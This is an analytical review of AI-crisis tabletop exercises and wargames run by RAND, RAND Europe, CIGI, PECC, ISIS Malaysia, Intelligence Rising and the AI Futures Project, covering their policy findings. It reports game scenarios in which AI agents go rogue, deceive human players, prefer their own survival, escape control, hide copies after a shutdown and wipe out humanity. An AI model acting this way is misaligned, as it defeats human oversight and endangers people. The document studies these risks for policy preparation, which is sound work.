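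The pandemic and the race require different kinds of government work. To deal with the pandemic, officials need to find cases, slow the spread and produce treatments, much as they would with a natural virus. To deal with the race, they need to know who is trying to make a weapon and how to stop them. They also need to understand the virus's origin at once, because it shows what other groups could copy, whereas officials who concentrate on the pandemic may be content to leave that question for later.

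#### Force multiplier or game changer

Players' advice depended partly on whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. If AI mostly makes trained biologists faster, the number of people who could build a weapon remains fairly small. Governments can then watch known programmes, control access to dangerous samples and make it harder to order the necessary DNA. If AI lets people with little training do the same work, or lets experts design viruses that nobody could design before, those measures will be less effective.

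This judgement affects another question that divided the discussions: whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Restricting models looks better if there are too many possible attackers to watch. But it only works on models that somebody still controls, which excludes open-weight ones. It can also hamper vaccine researchers who need the same abilities. Shenk and colleagues list the tension between security and scientific and commercial progress as a separate key issue.

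ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a short third-party summary of the report, gives the players' answer more definitely. According to the summary, the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, and players consistently prioritized medical countermeasures, partnerships with companies and better threat detection. They also thought the government would have to both restrict access to AI and target malicious actors. RAND's own key takeaways don't go as far on containment, so that claim deserves some caution. The preference for resilience is easier to accept because it matches the priorities RAND reports.

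#### An accident is hard to deter

Players also had to consider where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence should be. A threat of retaliation can discourage a government from using a virus, but it does much less to prevent a laboratory accident. A government could also threaten to punish carelessness, but this would give the laboratory a reason to hide a leak when early warning would be most useful.

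The race to acquire weapons raises a different difficulty, which is deciding when to act. Suppose American intelligence finds that a hostile state has used AI to design a virus like the one already spreading, but has not made it. The state might want a weapon, or it might be designing likely variants to prepare a vaccine. A threshold at the design stage would catch weapons early but also a good deal of medical research, while a threshold at production might leave too little time to act. Better intelligence would help with either, and players asked for more intelligence and counterintelligence and the ability to monitor and analyse proliferation.

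Players nevertheless gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early-warning systems. This choice is sensible because such a system would help against an engineered virus, an accident or an ordinary new strain of influenza, so it would be useful even if no AI-designed virus ever appeared. The system's design would matter, because tests for known diseases could miss a new virus that might be detected by sequencing all the genetic material in a wastewater sample.

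The players may also have ranked early warning highest because they had all lived through COVID-19 and knew how much harm a late warning can do. They had no comparable experience of monitoring AI models for biological misuse, and people find it easier to ask for something they have already needed and lacked. Early warning does nothing to prevent the release of the virus, so the ranking may partly reflect doubt that prevention would work.

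### Players from business and civil society

Some of RAND's groups do not play the government. Smith and colleagues explain that these players are asked to use their own knowledge and experience on particular issues. *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) describes what business and civil society could do about risks from AI, based on observations from five RAND exercises, interviews and a targeted literature review.

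Cibralic and colleagues conclude that governments alone are unlikely to manage these risks in time, because private companies do most of the frontier research and regulation moves more slowly than the technology. They therefore look for steps that organisations could take under existing law. Developers of frontier models, cloud providers and companies that use AI in high-risk settings could set up separate AI risk teams with formal routes for escalating problems. They could also write safety cases, documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. For smaller companies that merely use AI, the researchers suggest starting with an executive responsible for AI, a list of where the company uses it, a way to sort those uses by risk, and procedures for a person to override it in consequential decisions.

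These procedures are modest, but they fill several of the gaps that players found in Robot Insurgency. A responsible executive would give officials somebody to call. Even a good government plan for working with ten thousand companies can fail if most of them have no such contact. An inventory would tell officials where the company uses AI, and a procedure for human override could make a targeted shutdown less disruptive.

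Cibralic and colleagues also see a role for organisations that neither build nor run AI systems. Investors, insurers and large customers could make safety a condition of doing business with them. Employers, unions, charities and community groups could plan for job losses, pay for retraining and give people credible information. Providing such information is relevant to Robot Insurgency, where players could not agree on what the government should ask of civilians. In an emergency, people may be more willing to take advice from their union or a local group than from a cabinet secretary they don't know.

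The framework rests on three kinds of evidence, so it is hard to know how much the games contributed. It also describes what companies could do rather than what they would do. An insurer can easily agree in an exercise to refuse cover to a reckless developer, but in practice it might lose a valuable customer to a competitor that asks fewer questions. This is why Cibralic and colleagues distinguish minimum steps from those that organisations need to coordinate.

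### Which needs recur

In Two Moonshots, players needed to know whether a company had built AGI; in Robot Insurgency, what a rogue agent could do; and in Viral Uplift, whether AI had changed the danger from biology. Much of the expertise needed to answer these questions would be inside AI companies, which would have an interest in the answers. A company that wants government support benefits if officials believe in its breakthrough, while one whose model has escaped or helped to design a virus would prefer officials to blame something else. The government therefore needs close links with AI companies and a way to check what they say.

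Those two needs conflict somewhat. Officials who are closer to a company will learn more but may find it harder to contradict the company. A team of government experts with guaranteed access to several companies' models would be a reasonable compromise, since it could compare the companies' claims and would not depend on any one company's goodwill.

Speed is also a recurring theme, but it means something different in each scenario. In Two Moonshots, players wanted to make decisions faster than the usual process allows. In Robot Insurgency, they mainly wanted to find out who was responsible and organise a joint response within a week. The early-warning systems in Viral Uplift would give officials more time before they had to decide. A general call for faster government is too broad to help much with any of these. In Robot Insurgency, for example, quicker meetings would not have identified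 the attacker and might have led the committee to blame the wrong party sooner.

Other advice clearly reflects how the scenarios were written. Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise present China as the competitor from the beginning, so players predictably discussed how to counter it. In Robot Insurgency, groups considered an assertive response if China was behind the attack, and all four wanted to cooperate with China once they learned that it was not. These games are therefore weak evidence of whether American officials are generally hostile to China or open to working with it.

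The order of events probably matters too. In Two Moonshots, the players spend a turn worrying about the Chinese programme before the American company asks for help, so they will naturally see the request as a chance to win a race. If RAND reversed the turns, so that the American company claimed AGI first and China launched its programme afterwards, the same $200 billion might look like an anxious reaction, and an entente might attract more support. But the script does not fully determine what players choose, since those who received the same Two Moonshots briefing still split over whether to race or negotiate.

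The similarity of the findings across the three exercises is also weaker evidence than it looks. Gregory Smith co-wrote the after-action reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift, and all three sort their findings into key issues, capabilities and playbooks. The designers deliberately left the players short of facts and time, so the players were likely to ask for better information and faster action whatever the subject. But the format does not explain why they repeatedly wanted people who understand AI models, when they could have asked for more from spies or diplomats.

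### Towards a synthesis

Smith and colleagues planned to combine the results of different scenarios and look for capabilities useful in several of them. They also wanted enough runs of each scenario before judging which policies were best. Girven also promised an eventual synthesis, but RAND does not appear to have published one that covers all its scenarios. The closest is Sytsma (2026), *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which draws together the 26 games on economic disruption. It extends the programme beyond the security crises to a period in which economic stability, social legitimacy and technical control might all collapse, but it does not compare those crises.

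RAND says one common finding from its wider work on preparedness is that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. This is very likely true, but exercises that record which tools and plans players wish they had could hardly have led to any other finding.

A fuller synthesis would have to rank the requests across all the scenarios, and that ranking could differ from the ranking within each one. Suppose that the four crises are equally likely and equally damaging, and that better biological surveillance would cut the harm from Viral Uplift by 30 per cent but do nothing for the other three. It would then cut expected harm by 7.5 per cent overall. A team of AI experts that cut the harm from every crisis by 10 per cent would do more good, even if no group ever ranked it first. If Viral Uplift were twice as likely as each of the other crises, surveillance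 would cut expected harm by 12 per cent and be the better choice. Players can help to estimate how useful a tool would be, but estimates of how likely each crisis is have to come from another source.

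## Exercises with European and Canadian officials

In all four of those scenarios, the players advise an American president, whose country is home to most of the leading AI companies. Few other governments have such companies at home, and several have put public money into a domestic one to avoid depending on foreign companies. RAND Europe has run a scenario in which a publicly funded domestic company is the source of the problem.

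*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. They drew on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, and used RAND's "Day After" method. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members, for a total of 45 to 60, compared with 17 in the four runs of Robot Insurgency. The larger number of officials makes these sessions a better guide to how officials think.

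### FlowGPT and its open-weight rival

In turn 1, criminals are using a frontier model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government has publicly backed and funded the developer, so they could ask the company to suspend the criminals' accounts, tighten the model's safeguards, hand over records of misuse or take the model offline.

In turn 2, a competitor's open-weight model appears with the same capabilities and few safety constraints. Those requests are now nearly useless, because no company controls the copies that criminals use.

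Since the two models are equally capable, comparing the turns mainly shows how much it helps to have a company in control. If players recommend a measure in turn 1 and drop it in turn 2, such as suspending accounts, the measure depended on the developer. Repairing weak points in hospital networks is worth doing in both turns, so it is a better candidate for a no-regret action.

However, the two turns differ in more than open weights. The second model also has weaker safeguards, and attackers now have two models to choose from instead of one. Every group also met FlowGPT first, so if players were gloomier in turn 2, they might have been reacting to the open weights or to a worsening crisis. They may also have felt the loss of leverage keenly because they had just spent a turn using it. A group that started with the open-weight model might go straight to protecting hospitals and later treat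 FlowGPT's developer as a side issue.

The organisers could test this by reversing the order for half the groups. They would need several groups in each country, because with only three sessions they couldn't separate the effect of the order from the effect of nationality. The order they chose is more realistic, since open-weight models tend to catch up with the best closed models some months later.

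Turn 2 also weakens the case for acting in turn 1. If criminals can switch to a free model that is just as good, restricting FlowGPT hurts its developer and its honest customers but barely slows the attacks, as the developer would no doubt point out. But if the free model is still some months away, the restriction allows that much time for repairs, so it is most useful to a government that has repairs ready to make.

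### When cyberattacks become a national crisis

Robot Insurgency opens with a deadly attack, so its players had little reason to ask whether they were facing an emergency. The emergency in FlowGPT is harder to recognize. Criminals already attack companies, hospitals and town halls regularly without advanced AI, and a better tool might make the attacks faster and more numerous without any one of them standing out. In all three sessions, players debated when the pace and scale of the attacks would amount to a national crisis instead of a routine operational problem. Shamir and colleagues found that this debate took time players could have spent responding, and they list agreeing on escalation thresholds in advance among the priorities for preparation.

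Groups of senior officials apparently knew of no existing rule that would settle the debate. That is more revealing than the debate itself, which is unsurprising because the designers probably made the situation ambiguous on purpose.

Such a rule is hard to write. Attacks are easy to count, but a thousand fraudulent emails may matter less than one attack on an ambulance dispatch system. A crisis threshold based on lost services would be better, for example if emergency departments in two regions cannot admit patients for 12 hours. It could still miss a steady rise in smaller attacks that never closes a hospital. A government could limit the harm from a badly set threshold by making the consequence of crossing it modest. If ministers only had to meet within a few hours, a false alarm would take up an evening of their time, and officials would have less reason to argue about whether to raise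 the alarm.

### Acting against a national champion

A national champion is a company that a government promotes as its country's contender in an industry. FlowGPT resembles a sequel to Two Moonshots in which the government granted the company's request for support and now regrets it. To act against the developer, the government would have to admit a failure of governance and accept the political and economic consequences of opposing a strategic asset.

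The players also had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks themselves, so they depended on possibly biased assessments that the developer provided voluntarily. This considerably worsens the problem with the national champion, because a minister who once defended the funding in parliament has little incentive to question a reassuring report. Independent testers would give ministers better evidence and make it politically easier to act on, because a minister could say that the evidence had changed without having to explain a personal change of mind.

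Shamir and colleagues accordingly list independent technical capacity among the main priorities. One of the organisers, the UK AI Security Institute, does this kind of testing, so it was well placed to notice the gap but also has a professional interest in the recommendation. The American players in Robot Insurgency wanted something similar, which somewhat eases the concern about bias, although RAND ran that exercise too.

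The public money that makes a government reluctant to act could also give it some influence. Shamir and colleagues suggest using funding and procurement to obtain more information from developers. As in Two Moonshots, a government would have to settle the terms early, because its threat to withdraw the money is not very credible once it can't let the company fail. This approach would not help with the open-weight rival in turn 2 if its maker had never taken the government's money.

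### Whom to protect and whom to tell

According to Shamir and colleagues, national agencies had no baseline survey of which essential services and government networks were most vulnerable to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide what to protect first. The players in Robot Insurgency had the same difficulty with the American list of critical sectors. Some cyber agency may have better information than the officials in the room knew about, but a cabinet can't use an assessment it doesn't know exists.

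The players suggested protections such as limiting who could use the AI model and staging mock attacks on essential systems. The mock attacks seem like the better option because they would supply part of the missing baseline and would be just as useful against the open-weight model.

Advice to the public depends on the same baseline. Players found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. For example, a hospital's IT manager can act on an instruction to install a particular update that night, but a televised warning about AI would mostly worry patients. To send that instruction, the government has to know which hospitals use the vulnerable software.

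The sessions also raised the question of whether to share intelligence about the attacks only within a small network of trusted governments or broadly, even with potential adversaries. Criminals with an open-weight model can attack anyone and route their attacks through computers in any country, so there is a good case for sharing it broadly. But others could use a detailed account of an attack to repeat it, and the account may reveal what the sender's intelligence services can see. Governments could share the fix widely and give the details only to trusted partners, though someone would still have to sort the material quickly. The players thought they needed international cooperation but that negotiating it during the crisis was too slow, which is a reason to agree on the sorting rules beforehand.

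Players also saw the crisis as an opportunity, because it brought the attention, money and political will for lasting improvements. This is sensible, but it gives officials who want a bigger budget an incentive to declare a crisis early. That is another reason to agree on the threshold for declaring a crisis while no one's budget depends on it.

### Differences between the three countries

The published summary pools the three sessions and reports the same main issues for all of them. This is only weak evidence that the problems are not specific to one country's way of governing, because the designers gave every group a scenario that included a national champion and an unverifiable risk.

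There are reasons to expect differences between countries. French officials could easily think of a real company in place of FlowGPT, since France has Mistral, an AI company that its leaders have openly championed. Dutch officials would have had to imagine a national champion, and may have found it easier to sacrifice as a result. In Germany, the federal states run the police and much of the public administration, so a national crisis threshold would have to work for them too. But one session per country could not establish any of these differences, because the views of a single forceful participant in the Dutch session, for example, could easily be mistaken for a Dutch point of view.

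### Five futures in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They discussed several scenarios for the world in 2030 and what governments should do about them. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the scenarios and summarises the discussion.

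They built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how capable AI becomes (five levels), whether people can reliably control it (yes or no), and how many developers are at the frontier (many, two or one). They selected five of the 30 possible combinations. Three of the five involve artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Cass-Beggs and da Mota's view |
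|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but more reliable and widely used | Misuse | Highly unrealistic, useful as a lower bound |
| Precarious Precipice | Short of AGI and mostly controllable | Arms races, accidents and people losing their role in decisions | Continues recent progress |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more ASIs under human control | War between their owners | Reliable control highly unrealistic by 2030 |
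| Hyperpower | One ASI under human control | Global tyranny | Reliable control highly unrealistic by 2030 |
| Rogue ASI | One or more ASIs that nobody controls | Human extinction | A serious possibility if ASI comes soon |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota thus doubted three of their five scenarios. They included AI Stall to separate the effects of wider use from those of better technology, and the two with controlled superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. They favoured extreme cases because they thought governments neglect them. The AI agents in Precarious Precipice can complete programming tasks that take an expert several hours or days, which the best real models could already often do by late 2026.

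The judgements of plausibility come mostly from Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who report no vote or ranking by the participants. Their main finding is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The choice of scenarios strongly influenced this finding, since a group that spends much of its day on superintelligence will probably recommend preparing for it. Their better argument, which does not rely on the workshop, is that even a five per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would be too large to ignore, given what is at stake. This is convincing for plans, which take few resources to make, but less so for measures that would have serious downsides if superintelligence never came.

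#### The same system with a different owner

Participants responded very differently to two versions of Hyperpower, one in which the United States has the only superintelligence and one in which China does. In the American version, they debated how much good the system might do and identified nuclear war as the main risk, because an adversary might strike before the gap in power became too large. In the Chinese version, they identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen".

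Several participants explained the difference by describing the United States as Canada's ally. When asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some suggested that the pragmatic approach was to hope to be on America's good side. The question was relevant in March 2025, when President Trump was talking about making Canada the 51st state. Canada could have very little say over a superintelligence in either country, so the participants' confidence depended on a guess about American intentions. The comparison is informal, and different people may have discussed the two versions. However, RAND's scenarios about China include no equivalent version in which players face an ally with the same technology.

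#### No regrets and necessary bets

Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their recommendations into "no regrets" policies and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one of the futures. The no-regrets policies include defending digital systems, monitoring AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and keeping physical stores of knowledge in case the internet has to be shut down. The bets include emergency off switches for superintelligence and an international agreement that could enforce a moratorium on building it.

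Governments would normally adopt the first group and only prepare the second. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments may need to implement both as soon as possible, because AI could advance too suddenly for them to start later, and they call the cost relatively modest. But some of the bets conflict, so a government could prepare all of them but not fully carry them all out. For AI Stall they recommend removing regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption, while for Precarious Precipice they recommend international limits on adoption if it goes too far. A worldwide moratorium would also be costly for the countries and companies that expect to profit most from AI.

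### Acting inside a future

Participants in the Ottawa exercise could recommend an "AI mission office", incident reports modelled on aviation safety and limits on dangerous models without choosing between them or offending a minister. That freedom is useful early on, because people can consider many possible futures and notice problems that no single scenario would contain. It also makes a long list of recommendations almost inevitable.

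Players in the FlowGPT sessions saw only one future, so they could not learn whether it was the right one to prepare for. But they did encounter obstacles that a list leaves out. Participants in Ottawa said governments should monitor AI capabilities and decide in advance which developments would trigger a response. In the European exercise, officials could not agree on whether they were in a crisis even after the attacks had begun. Governments probably need triggers based on both what AI systems can do and the harm they are causing, but the European exercise suggests that even triggers based on harm would be hard to apply.

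The two formats also raise different concerns about who should control AI. One participant in Ottawa observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which "ASI was in fewest hands", and the workshop's recommendations favour distributed control. In FlowGPT's second turn, control is about as distributed as it can get, and the government has less power to stop the attacks. The two views are compatible if distributed control means that several institutions must agree before anyone uses a powerful system, but they conflict if it means that everyone has a copy. A cabinet facing an open-weight model has to resolve this ambiguity, which a discussion can leave open.

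### Shipping delays and silent agencies in Asia

Two exercises in Asia add evidence on crisis thresholds. On 24 August 2026, the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC) ran one in Dalian, China, alongside a meeting of senior officials from APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. About 40 people from governments, business, universities and think tanks spent three rounds responding to a simulated disruption to regional shipping and trade. PECC divided them into a North Pacific and a South Pacific group and asked them to act as "regional experts", so their roles carried less authority than a cabinet's would (PECC, 2026).

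In every round, the organisers had each player privately record how concerned they were, how serious the economic impact looked, and how well they understood the cause. This works better than relying on notes, which mostly record the views of the people who talk. Luo and Miailhe (2026) report that concern and expected impact rose sharply from the second round, while understanding stayed low until late in the exercise. They conclude that a response plan will start too late if it begins only once somebody has confirmed the cause.

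Players' understanding was low partly because the designers decided when to reveal the cause. The more interesting result is that concern rose anyway, which means players wanted to act before they knew the cause. This supports a crisis threshold based on effects, such as ships unable to unload, which officials can observe before they know whether AI is involved.

The disruption turned out to come from interactions between AI systems, each of which was seeking efficiency as its operator intended. There was no attacker to identify, so faster attribution, which RAND's American players wanted, would have been little help. Both groups instead asked for a cooperation channel agreed in advance, clear responsibility with a person involved, and common standards.

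ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia’s security sector* (2026) describes a September exercise the think tank held with US Embassy support. In a scenario with three escalating phases, policymakers, security agencies, regulators and business representatives advised ministers during four weeks of AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation. They too lacked clear thresholds, and the organisers suggest a traffic-light system for attacks that combine disinformation with damage to infrastructure.

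The players mostly stayed within their own agencies, although the facilitators had told them they could work together. ISIS Malaysia suggests that the agencies may have no relationships or procedures for cooperating, or that the players may simply have been keeping to their assigned roles. Joint training would help in the first case, but in the second the exercise is weak evidence about how Malaysian agencies work together. Running the exercise again with mixed teams would be an inexpensive way to find out which explanation is right.

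The organisers also admit a design flaw. Players decided to open investigations in phase 1 but abandoned them in phase 2, because the next situation report did not reflect the decision. A main finding was that officials were unsure what to do after an investigation ended, including whether the results should go through the Attorney General's Chambers before anyone named a culprit. A script that let players finish an investigation would have let the organisers observe how they handled that decision.

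## Games between rival states and companies

In a free-play game, the Malaysian players could have finished their investigation, because opening one would have changed the story. AI progress can also depend on what the players do in such a game, whereas FlowGPT's open-weight rival appeared in turn 2 regardless of what the European officials did in turn 1, and RAND's rogue agents spread on a fixed schedule. When rival teams are building the AI, the game's designers need rules for how fast it improves, so that a team can speed up its own research or sabotage another team's.

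The two best-documented games of this kind are Intelligence Rising, developed by academics at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State, and an exercise from the AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising grew out of role-plays that began in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes the early format, in which players chose their own roles and took any action they could think of, and a facilitator decided the results. After about 30 events, the designers added rules, which made patterns across games easier to see.

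The structured game has four teams. The player briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, lists them as the United States, China, Tencent and Alphabet (Google's parent company). Some games use Microsoft or Baidu instead. *Intelligence Rising*, an introduction from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes two-year turns and sessions of about four hours.

Each turn starts with negotiation. The teams then commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator works out all the results together. Each team gets only two policy actions, which can be anything from a tax on AI companies to a naval blockade, so it has to choose what to focus on. It also decides how to use its AI research capacity, and it may keep either kind of decision secret.

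Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which advances must come before others. The online version, which the designers built during the pandemic, has two branches, one for AI that understands language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and last level contains systems that would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that reaches this level still has to roll dice to find out whether its system is safe.

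The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, and uses these scores to resolve policy actions. Another score measures global stability. New AI products can create "concerns", such as unemployment, which lower stability until someone uses an action to address them.

### An invented turn

The following turn is invented, including the exact dice rule, but it uses the game's main mechanisms. In 2028, Alphabet has five units of research capacity. It rolls one die for each unit it assigns to the next level of the language branch, and succeeds if any die shows a six. Assigning all five units gives it about a 60 per cent chance. During the negotiation, the American players offer Alphabet a government contract if it moves one unit to safety research. Alphabet agrees, which lowers its chance to about 52 per cent.

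The American government then publicly starts inspecting large models and secretly tries to hack Tencent. The Chinese government publicly proposes a joint safety institute and secretly bribes an Alphabet engineer. Tencent has told everybody it is working on medical software but is secretly putting all its capacity into catching up with Alphabet.

Alphabet rolls a six and launches a product that replaces many call-centre workers. This creates a concern about unemployment, and global stability drops from seven to six. The American hack succeeds, so the facilitator privately tells the US team about Tencent's project. The bribe also works, so China now has most of Alphabet's new method.

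In the next turn, the American players have only two actions to deal with unemployment, a secret Chinese project and an approaching election. If they use both on problems they can already see, they do nothing to prepare for the fourth level. In this game, China steals an American company's research because one team chose to attempt it and nobody on the other side used an action on security, whereas the designers of a scripted exercise could simply announce the theft.

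### Three facilitators' memories

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. It relies mostly on the memories of the three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and rating how prominent eleven themes had been, but they did so for only 17 games.

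Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators a summary of their own forms. Each facilitator then independently listed the insights policymakers most need, the patterns that recurred, and how running the game had changed their views. Finally, they met to group and discuss their answers.

This procedure is a reasonable way to stop one person's memory from dominating. But the three had designed the game together and shared lessons from it for years, so their recollections were not independent. They also describe most patterns with rough frequencies such as "most games" or "quite a few", and 26 games have no form to check these against.

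The list of hosts is more precise.

| Who hosted the game | Games |
|---|---|
| University courses | 7 |
| Think tanks and non-profits | 7 |
| Training courses outside universities | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

There is no category for governments, though officials may have attended as individuals or in one of the three "other" groups. Courses and student groups hosted 19 of the 43 games. In at least 25 games, most players were working in AI development or governance or training to do so. They probably knew much less than a typical cabinet about running a ministry, though more about AI.

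### Slow governments, stolen models and national blocs

In most games, companies advanced faster than governments could respond. Government teams struggled to invent useful policies and mostly reacted to existing problems. Some were still working on misinformation and data governance when companies were automating jobs on a large scale or approaching the last level. Even governments that acted firmly on safety early on sometimes lost interest later. Global stability, which starts at seven out of ten, could fall to two or three by the fourth turn.

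Governments' slow response is the finding that matters most to officials, but much of it comes from the game's design. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The limit on actions also makes governments look slow, since each can do only two things in two years. In reality, a labour ministry can deal with unemployment while the defence ministry deals with Tencent. Still, the rules allowed players to act early, and most didn't. The games are therefore fairly good evidence that people find it hard to give limited attention to a problem that hasn't arrived yet, and weaker evidence about how quickly governments work.

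Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and it often surprised the victims late in the game. It was most disruptive when one bloc led in AI research and the other in cyber power, which happened surprisingly often. The bloc behind in research could then steal the lead in the final turn. Companies and governments sometimes pooled their cyber power for defense, but attackers could still succeed with a good roll. A government that waits to protect a model until its value is obvious may act too late. This lesson does not depend much on how often theft occurred in the games.

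Teams also allied by nationality. Players representing the Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. American companies usually sided with the US government, but they often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation, and were much more likely than the Chinese company to hide their actions from their government. Players representing China took AI safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States. Most players came from Europe and North America, so these findings about China partly reflect how Westerners imagine it.

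Nationalisation shows the facilitators' own influence more clearly. They report that China can fully nationalise its AI companies while Western governments cannot easily do so, and that this often helps China. But when an American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require an extra dice roll to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. This reflects a sensible judgement about American politics, but the facilitators brought that judgement to the game rather than learning it from play.

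Several teams often reached the last level in the same turn, and each then rolled separately to see whether its system was safe. If any roll failed, the story ended badly. If three systems each have a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is only 34 per cent, so a race can be very dangerous even if every team is fairly careful.

Players had trouble escaping the race. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Players rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected.

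No team delayed deploying a finished system because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game and many players already knew the arguments for caution. This is probably partly because the players had been playing for hours and the game was about to end, so a team that waited might never have found out what it had built. A real company could wait and still find out later. In some games, players paused before anyone reached the last level, and the facilitators found that those games often went better.

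### Former officials in Paris

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris whose 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator, Gruetzemacher, told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. By 2027 in the game, human-level AI was within reach, but nobody had put resources into safety research that turn.

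Gruetzemacher warned the players that a catastrophe was now only a matter of time and that their best hope was to collaborate, but they kept racing. One team eventually deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

Although the facilitator chose the consequences, the players evidently made their own decisions, since they ignored fairly direct advice. TIME does not say how many former officials took part or separate their choices from those of the academics and researchers, so it is unclear whether the officials argued for caution.

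### A player who acts as the AI

One participant plays the AI in the AI Futures Project's exercise, whereas nobody does in Intelligence Rising. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in a game with about a dozen people. Other participants played the US President, a chief of staff and a single representative of everybody working on AI safety.

Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's goals. The AI he rolled was not evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. With a luckier roll, it might have shared human values. The organisers leave the AI's goals to chance because they believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended.

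| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered by a turn | Two years | A few months, in 30 minutes of play |
| What drives AI progress | The teams' research choices and dice | The pace forecast in *AI 2027* |
| Who plays the AI | Nobody | A participant |
| When dice help settle whether the AI is safe | When a team is ready to deploy it | Before the AI player makes any plans |

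In Intelligence Rising, a team learns from a dice roll that its system is unsafe. When a person plays the AI instead, that player can deceive the others by giving good advice for hours while pursuing a different goal, and the others have to decide how far to trust the AI.

It is hard for a person to play an AI that is much cleverer than any person. Adler admits that a real superintelligence would probably have come up with better plans. This could make the game too easy for the humans, but it could also be too hard if everyone assumes the AI will succeed at whatever it tries. One reader of *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a 2026 essay by a game designer, suggests letting an online audience play the AI together, which would at least give it more ideas than any one player could have.

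*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in Washington that also used the *AI 2027* scenario. The AI went rogue so conspicuously that the players agreed to an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers. RAND's players in Robot Insurgency had doubted whether a shutdown on that scale was possible. This one took a few months, and by then a copy of the AI was hiding on a handful of computers. Nobody played out what the copy did next, but the players largely agreed at the end that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, partly because they had also unplugged every AI that might have helped them fight back.

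Another participant played two versions of the AI Futures exercise. In the first, an American government that was unusually competent and alarmed about AI led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the competent and alarmed one, while the other players behaved roughly as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

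The participant attributes the outcome to the two governments' very different bargaining positions. The United States had more computing power and influence, so China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and not worried, and even partners such as Brazil were afraid to support China's proposal.

The explanation is plausible, but two games are too few to establish it. The AI's goals were also set by chance, so the AI may simply have been more dangerous in the second game. One of the organisers thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal, though the story began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. Even so, this is a good use of free play, because a simulated cabinet in Washington that recommends a treaty needs a team playing China to test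 whether Beijing would have any reason to sign.

### Have serving officials played?

No public account clearly shows a serving official playing either of these games. The officials in Paris had left government, and the Washington account mentions "(ex-)government big shots", which could include serving officials. Some of these games promise anonymity, so players may have kept quiet about taking part. Serving officials clearly did take part in the crisis meetings in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where Shamir and colleagues worked with senior government policymakers.

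The best evidence that serving officials have played rivals in an AI race is Jake Sullivan's account of a White House planning process. Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, told TIME that he started the process in 2022 to plan for the possible arrival of AGI. Representatives of the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce met in the Situation Room with officials from the White House science office and the intelligence community. They tried to anticipate what the United States and China would do, partly by "playing them against each other" under different circumstances.

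This sounds much like free play, although Sullivan did not describe any rules. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended. Outsiders can therefore read about dozens of games played by students, researchers and company staff, but not about the games whose players had the authority to act on the lessons.

### Designers who also decide what happens

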